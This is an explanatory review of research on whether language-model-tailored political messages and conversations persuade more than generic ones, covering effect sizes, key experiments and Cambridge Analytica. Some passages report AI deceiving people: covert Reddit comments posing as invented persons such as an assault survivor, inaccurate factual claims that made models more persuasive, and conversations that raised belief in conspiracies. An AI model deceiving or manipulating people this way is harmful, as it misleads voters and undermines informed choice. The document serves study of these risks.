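# Does AI-personalized microtargeting make political persuasion substantially more effective?

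## What political microtargeting is and how well it worked before language models

Political microtargeting means using data about voters to choose or write a political message for a small group of them, or for a single voter. For a long time, the number of versions was limited because people had to write each one. Large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have removed most of that work. It is less clear that tailoring makes a message more persuasive, since a well-written message may change just as many minds without being adapted to each reader.

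Researchers disagree about whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found across four studies with 1,788 participants that messages personalized by ChatGPT were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4, found that tailored messages persuaded people but showed no advantage over the best untailored one. The disagreement predates language models. According to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, most scholars accept that microtargeting persuades, but critics dispute its assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, contrasts the popular claim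 that microtargeting can swing elections with political science research that finds advertisements have small and uniform effects.

Researchers measure persuasion in different ways, which makes results harder to compare. The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in average agreement between people who received it and a control group who did not, in points on a scale from 0 to 100 unless another unit appears. Perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive people say a message is, and a reader can rate a message highly without changing their mind. Personalization, or tailoring, means giving a language model data about the recipient so that it can fit its text to them. A generic message aims to persuade anyone and uses no such data. A mismatched message is tailored to traits the recipient does not have. A static message is a text read once, rather than a back-and-forth conversation.

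The most important measure is the targeting gain, which is how much more persuasive it is to give each person a tailored message than to give everyone the best generic message. An experiment that compares tailored messages only with mismatched ones cannot measure this gain, because a mismatched message may well persuade less than a generic one.

### When targeting can help

Targeting can help only if different people respond best to different messages. For example, an electorate might have two equal groups, and a campaign might have two messages, A and B, that move each group's opinion by the following number of points.

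| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone gets B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Each group gets its better message | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Each group gets its worse message | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The best single message averages 4 points and perfect targeting averages 5.5, so the gain from targeting is 1.5 points. Now suppose instead that A moves Group 1 by 6 points and Group 2 by 5, while B moves them by 3 and 2. Group 1 responds more strongly to both messages, but A is the better choice for both groups, so the gain from targeting is zero. A campaign could use this difference to decide whom to contact first, but it would have no reason to send the groups different messages.

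Stated generally, let $p_g$ be the share of voters in group $g$, and $e(m,g)$ the effect of message $m$ on that group. For a campaign that knows exactly who belongs where, the targeting gain is

$$\sum_g p_g \max_m e(m,g) \;-\; \max_m \sum_g p_g\, e(m,g).$$

In the first term, each group gets the message that works best for it, while in the second, every group gets the one message with the best average. The two terms are equal whenever the same message works best in every group.

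Real campaigns do not know exactly who belongs in which group. In the table's case, a campaign that classifies a share $q$ of each group correctly gets an average of $5.5q + 2.5(1-q)$, which beats the single message's 4 points only if $q$ is above one half. At 70 percent accuracy, the gain shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.6. The threshold is this low only because A and B do equally well overall. If A moved Group 2 by 4 points instead of 2, A alone would average 5 while perfect targeting would still average 5.5, so the campaign would have to classify more than three quarters of people correctly for targeting to beat sending everyone A.

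### Whether voters differ enough

The largest body of evidence against such differences comes from the 2016 US presidential campaign. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran the same experiment in 29 weeks between March and Election Day. Each time, they randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to watch either current campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then asked them about the candidates. They tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved people's rating of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

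The effects were similarly small across groups. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside battleground states, and attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones. The one partial exception was that Democrats, unlike Republicans, responded more to advertisements supporting their own party than to those supporting the other. This difference is of little use for choosing messages, since Democratic campaigns would not run pro-Republican advertisements anyway. The team concluded that expensive efforts to target or tailor advertisements "require careful consideration".

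This is good evidence that no hidden group of voters is extremely persuadable, but weaker evidence that the targeting gain is zero. The surveys were short and did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, which are the traits that enthusiasts for microtargeting care about. Three of the four statistical tests failed to reject uniform effects, but this does not show that the effects were uniform, and an *Errata* note to the paper corrects one of those three P-values from 0.96 to 0.0961. The fourth test did reject uniformity. Across combinations of advertisement and voter group, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects on candidate ratings was 0.15 scale points, which is small in absolute terms but three times the average effect. Some of this spread must come from advertisements that work better on everybody, or groups that respond more to every advertisement,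 and neither produces a targeting gain. The rest could produce a gain that is large as a percentage but small in scale points.

A direct test that Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues ran in 2022 found roughly that. They published it in 2023 as *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*; MIT News' *Study* gives the university's account. They gathered video advertisements for two causes, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one advertisement or read only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a machine learning model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. In the second phase, more than 5,000 participants received the basic information alone, the advertisement that had done best in the first phase, a random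 advertisement, or the one the model picked for them. The model based its picks on between one and four of each person's characteristics.

The targeted advertisements were about 70 percent more effective than the single best advertisement. If the best advertisement moved support by 2 points, for example, the targeted ones would move it by about 3.4. The 70 percent improvement is a targeting gain by the definition above because the comparison is with the best message. The gain was large on one of the two policies but not clearly present on the other, and a second experiment, built around a less common campaign situation, produced smaller benefits.

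More surprisingly, matching on one characteristic, such as party affiliation, worked as well as matching on several, such as ideology, age and moral values together. Perhaps the other characteristics added little once party was taken into account, or perhaps 23,000 people were too few to learn how four characteristics combine. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but the practical result for campaigns is similar, since few could collect much better data. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out to MIT News that a company selling widgets through Facebook learns who bought one and can keep adjusting, whereas a campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed. Campaigns do run their own tests. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed an archive of 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more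 than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020, but these too measured survey responses rather than votes.

### Matching advertisements to personality

The best-known evidence for finer targeting, based on personality, comes from consumer advertising. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues published field experiments on Facebook that reached over 3.5 million people. According to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, the researchers predicted users' personalities, showed them matching advertisements, and recorded differences in what they bought. They focused on two traits, extraversion and openness to experience, and did not claim that the method would work on everyone. The study attracted so much attention largely because it measured purchases, a much more concrete outcome than survey answers.

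Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the comparison was not properly randomized. An experiment with two advertisements works only if similar people see each one, and advertising platforms do not ensure this. *The A-B Test Deception*, a later analysis of the same problem, describes how a platform's algorithms deliver each advertisement to its own optimized mix of users, even when the advertiser set up the audiences to be alike. If Facebook happened to show the matching advertisement to the keener shoppers within an audience, sales would rise, and researchers would wrongly attribute the increase to the fit between message and personality.

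In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original researchers agreed that delivery algorithms could in general threaten the validity of field studies like theirs, but argued that this was unlikely to account for their pattern of results. They may be right that an effect exists, but its size remains in doubt because nobody can say how much of the measured difference came from delivery. The results may also not carry over from purchases to votes, since someone browsing for a small purchase may have no settled preference for an advertisement to overcome, while most voters already favor a party.

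### Cambridge Analytica

The idea that personality data could win elections became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on American campaigns. The group it belonged to advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Some of the data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic whose Facebook app included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data on their Facebook friends, and Facebook put the total number of people affected at up to 87 million. Kogan used this data to model personality traits, and his company sold the consultancy data that eventually covered about 30 million registered US voters.

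The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, examined 700 terabytes of seized and volunteered data and reported its findings in a final letter to Parliament. The claimed 5,000 data points per person looked like an exaggeration. One nationwide consumer file held 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, but the voter files held about 50 per person, and the personality inventories held 10 per person for 30 million people. The company relied mainly on freely available software and standard methods to analyze the data. Its models had some success in predicting the attributes of people in their training data, but were probably much less accurate on anyone else. Company staff also doubted the predictions and worried about what their leaders were saying in public. The models' probable inaccuracy is more damaging than the inflated data counts, because any gain from targeting depends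 on classifying people correctly.

The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data had informed advertising in the 2016 US presidential election, but it could not establish from the records whether any specific data had been used in any specific part of a campaign. His data could not have been used in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, because the data the company received from him covered American voters. The company's only work for the Leave side was a limited analysis of a party's membership data.

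None of this proves that the advertisements had no effect. Estimating an effect would have required a record of who saw which advertisement and a comparable group who saw none, and the investigation found neither. It was an inquiry into data protection, and it did find serious failings there. Two years earlier, Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had written that "we may never know" whether the use of personal data had influenced people's votes without their knowledge. SCL's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018) reproduces the passage.

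### How far ordinary campaigning moves votes

An effect large enough to swing millions of votes would have been far out of line with the effects of other campaigning. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising in American elections, and added nine of their own on doorstep visits. Their best guess was that contact within two months of a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800, which they treat as zero. The most optimistic figure they thought the earlier experiments could support was 1 in 175. Their explanation is that by then voters have already heard the arguments from the news and can use their party affiliation to decide.

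Campaign contact is more persuasive when those conditions don't hold. In ballot measure campaigns, where the options have no party labels, contact shifted the vote by about 3 percentage points on average. Contact long before a general election also seemed to work when researchers measured its effect immediately, but the effect had disappeared in the studies that measured it again later.

Online advertising looks no stronger. A research brief from the Cato Institute describes an experiment in which researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds before the 2020 US election. They detected no effect, even among the users who would have seen the most advertisements. Small effects can still matter in a close race. Coppock and colleagues point out that their experiments measured the effect of one extra advertisement in a contest in which hundreds of thousands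 aired, so the total could be consequential if the effects add up.

Kalla and Broockman found one kind of targeting that appeared to work in general elections. When a candidate held unusually unpopular positions, opponents could sometimes identify voters torn between their party and the issue, and tell them about those positions. But identifying these voters required much more than a commercial database. One successful mail campaign surveyed individual voters beforehand, though most voters do not answer such surveys. The organization that worked with Kalla and Broockman instead ran large field experiments early in the election cycle to learn which groups would respond, then moved its resources towards them. Even these experiments found persuadable groups only in some elections.

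## Single messages tailored by a language model

To tailor a message with a language model, a campaign writes a prompt (the model's instructions) that includes what it knows about a person and the position it wants to promote. The model returns a finished text within seconds. In an example from the University of Oxford (2024), a 28-year-old liberal, non-religious woman with a college degree and a 61-year-old conservative, religious man who only finished high school would get very different messages.

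Experiments have produced seemingly contradictory results on whether messages tailored by a language model persuade better than one good message for everyone. Much of the contradiction comes from differences in what researchers compared the tailored messages with, and in whether they measured people's opinions or only how people rated the messages.

### Matched against mismatched messages

The political experiments by Matz and colleagues were about climate change. They had ChatGPT write five short appeals for climate action, each for people who care about a particular "moral foundation". Psychologists use these foundations, which are loyalty, care, fairness, purity and authority, to classify what people consider when they judge right and wrong. The prompts did little more than name the foundation. The fairness appeal was about the harm to poor communities and people of color, and the loyalty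 appeal was about protecting one's community and country.

In one experiment, 192 people divided 100 points among the five appeals according to how persuasive they found them. People who scored higher on loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching appeal, but the effects were modest. People one standard deviation above average on fairness gave the fairness appeal about a quarter of a standard deviation more points, and the effects for loyalty and authority were slightly smaller. There was no clear effect for care or purity.

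Another experiment matched the appeals to political ideology, since liberals tend to put more weight on care and fairness, and conservatives more on the other moral foundations. Its 196 participants rated each appeal separately and said how much, up to $100, they would donate to the politician making it. Matching appeals did better again, but people one standard deviation more liberal said they would donate only about $2 more to politicians who used the liberal-leaning appeals. In the strictest version, each of 320 people saw a single appeal, based on either fairness or loyalty, so nobody could compare versions. People still rated the appeal as more effective when it suited their ideology, but the match had no significant effect on how much they said they would donate.

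None of these experiments included a generic appeal, so, as the team acknowledges, they cannot show whether matching helped or mismatching hurt.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) has the same gap. The researchers studied openness to experience, a personality trait that separates people who seek new experiences from those who prefer familiar and traditional ones. They took ten real political advertisements from Facebook in Britain and used a predictive model to score how well each would appeal to open people. Two groups of participants, 440 people and then 804, rated how persuasive they found the advertisements. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite existing advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it, and repeated the experiment with about 800 people for each model.

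For each person $i$ and advertisement $j$, they put both openness scores on a common scale and took the distance between them:

$$\text{mismatch}_{ij} = |z(\text{openness}_i) - z(\text{openness}_j)|.$$

Ratings fell as the distance grew. The coefficients were −0.07 and −0.08 for the real advertisements and −0.03 for ChatGPT's versions. For GPT-3's versions the coefficient was −0.01, which narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.057). The smaller effects for the rewritten advertisements may be more informative, because two versions of the same advertisement share a subject. The ten real advertisements differed in subject as well as style, so open people may have liked some of them for their subject.

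### Ratings and changed minds

Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 responses to show what such small effects could mean at scale. Going from the median mismatch to a perfect match moved 2,490 more people past the midpoint of the five-point persuasiveness scale, and going from the worst match to the best moved 11,405 more. They note that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections.

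But the 2,490 people in the simulation only moved from rating an advertisement slightly unpersuasive to rating it slightly persuasive. The experiments did not measure participants' views on the issues, let alone their votes. The researchers defend their measure by citing a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) that found a correlation of 0.41 between self-reported persuasion and attitudes or intentions. That correlation is real, but it leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained and does not justify counting each improved rating as a changed mind. The comparison is also with a moderately ill-fitting advertisement, which a sensible campaign would not send even without tailoring.

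*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also supports the distinction. In its experiments, the conversational style of a chatbot asking for charitable donations changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave. The lack of a donation effect in the strictest climate experiment fits this pattern, although 320 people may have been too few to detect one.

People's preference for text that matches their personality seems hard to remove by telling them about the tailoring. When Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written iPhone advertisements to suit different personalities, the matching effects did not change significantly. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, got a similar result with pop-up warnings on political advertisements.

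### Tailored against generic messages

Matz and colleagues made one comparison with generic text, but for consumer goods. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and picked the most extreme of each person's openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. ChatGPT then wrote each person two advertisements tailored to that trait, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers. It also wrote five generic advertisements for each product, and every participant saw one of those too.

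Among the first advertisements people saw, the tailored Rome text scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and people were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. For the sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and about $5, neither of them significant. The team suggests that a trip gives a writer more to personalize than a shoe does, and that matching may matter more for expensive purchases.

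The Rome result is the paper's best evidence that tailoring can beat generic text, but the generic text was not a strong comparison. The prompt asked only for a short advertisement, and the team did not test several and keep the best one. In the paper's printed examples, all three tailored advertisements for Rome are also noticeably longer than the generic one, which could explain some of the difference.

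For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts ran a much larger test on political issues. They recruited 8,587 Americans online, and the sample leaned liberal. Each participant reported ten facts: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. For the tailored messages, they gave GPT-4 between one and nine of these facts and asked for an argument of about 200 words to persuade that person, without mentioning the facts directly. For the mismatched messages, they gave it incorrect facts. The generic prompt also asked for the most persuasive argument possible, but contained no personal data. A control group read no message. All participants then answered five questions about the issue.

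The table gives the persuasive effect of each kind of message in points.

| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, generic messages significantly outperformed mismatched ones (P = 0.016). Tailored messages fell in between and did not differ significantly from generic messages (P = 0.226) or mismatched ones (P = 0.152).

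The NATO results show how both sides of the dispute can be right. Tailored messages did 4.7 points better than mismatched ones and 2.8 points worse than generic ones, and both differences were significant. If the researchers had left out the generic message, they would have reported a clear success for microtargeting. Tailored messages also did significantly worse than generic ones on China. On digital privacy they did somewhat better than generic ones, though not significantly, and mismatched messages did just as well, so fit with the reader cannot explain the difference. Hardly anyone changed their view on renewable energy, probably because support was already very high.

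Giving GPT-4 more facts made no clear difference. Each additional fact was associated with a gain of 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and no particular fact worked better than the others. People aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people, but this was the only difference the researchers found across several demographic comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

A different team, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), got a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against the position each person had taken at the start. The tailored messages drew on a longer list of facts, including income, marital status and home city as well as party and ideology. Messages moved people by about 2.5 to 4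 percentage points, and the tailored ones were not significantly better than the generic ones in either experiment. Tailoring also made no significant difference to whether people said they would vote for a candidate who held the position in the message.

The most favorable recent result for tailoring comes from charity appeals. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short posts for cancer charities and let each person divide real money, though only ten cents, between the charities and themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the other half. Each post was generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or mismatched, meaning tailored to someone quite different. In the first experiment, with 658 people, mismatched posts did worse and tailored posts had no significant advantage over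 generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7 percent of the money, significantly more than the 11.1 percent for generic posts, while mismatched posts received 11.0 percent.

These percentages combine the human posts with GPT-4.5's. For the second experiment, the team reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first but recruited new human writers, ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. The human posts may therefore plausibly explain the new advantage, although tailoring did not help them significantly more than it helped GPT-4.5's. When the team asked how persuasive the posts were in this experiment, GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts scored almost the same, 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale, while its mismatched posts scored 4.55.

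### Whether the tailoring was good enough

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their result. The most persuasive argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may predict a group's beliefs inaccurately and so tailor its arguments to the wrong ones. Or it may predict the group's average view accurately but write as if every member held it. Training on human feedback can narrow the range of opinions a model attributes to Democrats, for example, and a real Democrat may find the resulting stereotype off-putting. A better model could avoid these errors, but tailoring would still not help if the same argument works best for everyone.

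Experiments on non-political topics show how tailoring can make a message worse. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026), GPT-4 wrote Chinese advertisements for smartwatches and flu vaccination. At first, matching the text to the reader's personality helped in only one of four combinations of topic and trait. The smartwatch text for open, artistic people described "a timepiece of art" and included little about what the watch does, while the text for traditional people covered health data, calls and payments. Participants on average preferred the practical version, whatever their own personality. When the prompt fixed the product's main features and only the style varied, matching helped across several traits and topics. Even then, some versions appealed to everyone, such as an outgoing style for a music festival.

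The opposite problem may have affected the experiments by Argyle and colleagues. They found that GPT-4's tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same core arguments. The team wanted this, because it separates the effect of customization from the quality of the argument. But it also means that they mainly tested whether it helps to present the same argument differently to each person. The experiments were a weaker test of choosing a different argument for each person, which ought to produce larger gains.

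Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the ChatGPT experiments, made a similar complaint about the GPT-4 study in a letter to the journal, arguing that the model had not personalized its messages enough. They also called the null result "expected", because the study used simple demographics instead of rich psychological characteristics. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted that the messages were only slightly personalized. Readers of tailored messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the text would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to them. But they found the complaint about demographics puzzling, because decades of political science link party, race, age and gender to political attitudes, and campaigns have this information but rarely have psychological profiles. They added that they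 had measured attitude change in a large randomized experiment, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

The reply is more convincing about the choice of data. Two of the three climate experiments matched appeals to political ideology, which was also one of the ten facts available to GPT-4, so the contrast between demographics and psychology does not explain why the political results differ. The ChatGPT prompts did not contain rich information either, since each named or briefly described a single trait. Using self-reported facts also gave tailoring an advantage that campaigns using commercial data would not have. The complaint about weak personalization is harder to dismiss, because a model that used the same facts more skillfully might do better.

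Neither side has changed its position much since. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about Teeny and Matz's later work, reports that a common theme of the research is that individualized messages do better than generic ones, and suggests that demographic information may be too broad to be very useful. That summary overstates the benefit of tailoring, because the two largest political comparisons with generic text found no advantage. Teeny and Matz's review, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, proposes classifying studies by the personal data they use, the complexity of the personalization and the way people receive the message. The comparison used to test the tailored message matters at least as much as these three factors.

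### What the null results can rule out

The GPT-4 study found no significant difference between tailored and generic messages, but this does not show that they work equally well. If they were equally persuasive, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one more than a fifth of the time (P = 0.226). The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the targeting gain of roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points. A 70 percent improvement, like the one Tappin and colleagues found when they chose among tested videos, would have been 4.3 points here, far outside that range. An improvement of half a point would fit within it.

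Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 percentage points or more. The messages themselves moved people by only 2.5 to 4 points, so tailoring would have had to increase that effect by at least half for the team to detect it reliably. The same caution applies to the strictest climate experiment, which detected no effect on donations. Its confidence interval included zero, but also an effect as large as the one on ratings.

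Newer models may tailor messages better than GPT-4, so Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that their result might be a lower bound. But newer models may also write better generic messages, so the gain from targeting won't necessarily grow. Finding out whether a small gain exists would require much larger experiments, because the number of participants needed rises with the square of the precision. To detect an effect of half a point instead of 2 points, each of the experiments by Argyle and colleagues would have needed about 30,000 people.

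## Conversations tailored to the person

A conversation with a language model can be tailored to a person in two ways. A campaign can give the model data about the person beforehand, such as their age, party or current opinion, as it would for a static message. The model can also adapt during the conversation, by answering an objection the person has raised or dropping an argument that did not work. This requires no database, because people supply the information as they talk.

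Most experiments isolate only the effect of giving the model data about a person before the conversation. Researchers randomize whether the model receives this data, but in both conditions it reads and answers what the person writes. The comparison therefore measures what the data adds to a conversation that is already partly personal, and can't show how much adapting to the person's messages contributes.

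### Personal data in debates

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and three co-authors recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, arguing a randomly assigned side of one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents, human and AI, saw the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

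Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side were 81.2 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7) when they debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data than when they debated a human without it. This figure is a change in odds, not in the number of people who changed their minds. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive than the human 64.4 percent of the time. In a simpler analysis, its average advantage was 0.36 scale points, equivalent to 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

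That comparison changes two things at once, since the opponent is a machine and also has the data. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The published article reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Author Correction* that the odds were 48.7 percent higher with the data, with an interval from 2.9 percent lower to 127.6 percent higher (P = 0.07). The difference is therefore not statistically reliable, and the result is compatible with both no gain and a very large one. The team attributes this to the small groups, which is plausible with only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4.

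Other details make the experiment hard to apply to campaigns. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for evidence. Participants often defended a position they did not hold, and they tended to move towards the side they had argued in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data. Human opponents given the same data were not detectably more persuasive. GPT-4's texts were similar with and without the data on measures such as length, tone and use of pronouns, but these measures could easily miss a better choice of argument.

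Researchers at the University of Zurich made a similar comparison on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users explain an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a sexual assault survivor. For the personalized comments, the researchers used a second model to infer the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. According to the team's draft, personalized comments earned a delta 18 percent of the time and generic ones 17 percent.

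These figures are weak evidence. The draft was never peer reviewed, and users who came to the forum to hear the other side award deltas partly as a public courtesy. The invented identities may have made the comments more persuasive. Even the generic comments responded to a post in which the user had explained their reasons, so they were not fully generic. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter ethics reviews, and the team decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands.

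### The largest test of personalization

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect a small gain from personalization. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults either discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models or were in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

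The team personalized them in three ways:

- **In the prompt.** The model received the person's initial attitude score and their written explanation of it.
- **By fine-tuning.** The team trained models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the person's attitude, their explanation and nine other facts. These included age, party and ideology, but also how much the person knew about politics and how important they found the issue.
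- **With a reward model.** A second model scored 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would move the person most. In the personalized version, this second model also saw all of the personal data.

Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method's estimate exceeded 1 point in any experiment. A basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.34 points. The gain from personalization is about 5 percent of that effect, or about 8 percent at the top of the confidence interval.

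Since the interval excludes zero, the gain is probably real. The experiments on static messages were far too small to detect a gain of this size, so their null results don't contradict it. The gain may be small partly because people reveal their views as they talk, so after a few turns a model given no personal data has much of the information the personalized model started with.

The table compares personalization with the other changes the team tested.

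| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of the basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Reward model, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |

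Most of these changes increased persuasion roughly four to eight times as much as personalization did. The exception was the reward model, which helped less on commercial systems, perhaps because their candidate replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference. The developers' own training had a much larger effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size.

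The team also tested prompts based on theories of persuasion. One told the model to appeal to the person's core moral values, as the climate appeals in the previous section did. Another told it to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out the person's views at length before arguing. Both did significantly worse than the basic prompt, while the prompt to use facts and evidence did best. Conversations were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional factual claim they contained.

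The extra claims were less reliable. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The reward model also lowered the accuracy of open-source models by about 2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations that the team's statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, people's views moved by 15.9 points and nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. But conversations can persuade people of false things. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), AI conversations increased belief in conspiracy theories, though a later correction by another copy of the model more than reversed the effect.

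The advantage of factual prompts may not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same factual prompt on seven newer models. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT substantially less persuasive.

Larger models also bring smaller benefits than the table might suggest. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested static messages written by 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain required multiplying the size by the same factor. The largest models tested, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which the team estimated was at least 40 times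 smaller. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which the best models already did perfectly, suggesting that static messages are close to a ceiling in persuasiveness. In the later experiments on conversation, the gain from scale was also logarithmic, but it was unclear among commercial models.

### Adapting to what people say

Any benefit from adapting to the person would most likely show up as an advantage of conversation over static text. That advantage was 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5, and between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but their experiments were much smaller.

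The 3 to 3.6 points are the combined effect of adaptation and the other differences between conversations and static messages. The static messages were 200 words long, while the conversations lasted several turns and contained more claims. People who write replies may also pay more attention. Showing people equally long replies written for somebody else would better isolate the effect of adaptation, but none of these experiments did so.

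In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they found it convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with evidence that addressed each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. The researchers suspected that earlier corrections had failed because their evidence was too weak and too general. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs".

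*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), by the same three researchers, reports two experiments with 2,193 people in total that removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. In the first, the standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. Telling the model to inform rather than persuade made no detectable difference, and neither did warning people that it would try to change their minds. When the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The model still had information about what each person believed and why, so this information had little effect without facts.

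In the second experiment, some people read a single message that answered their stated reasons, with no chance to reply. This message had an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect (interval 58 to 101 percent), so most of the benefit does not require a back-and-forth. But the message was still tailored to the person's own argument, and neither experiment included a generic rebuttal of the same theory. The experiments therefore show that facts are necessary for a large effect, but not how much it matters that the facts fit the person.

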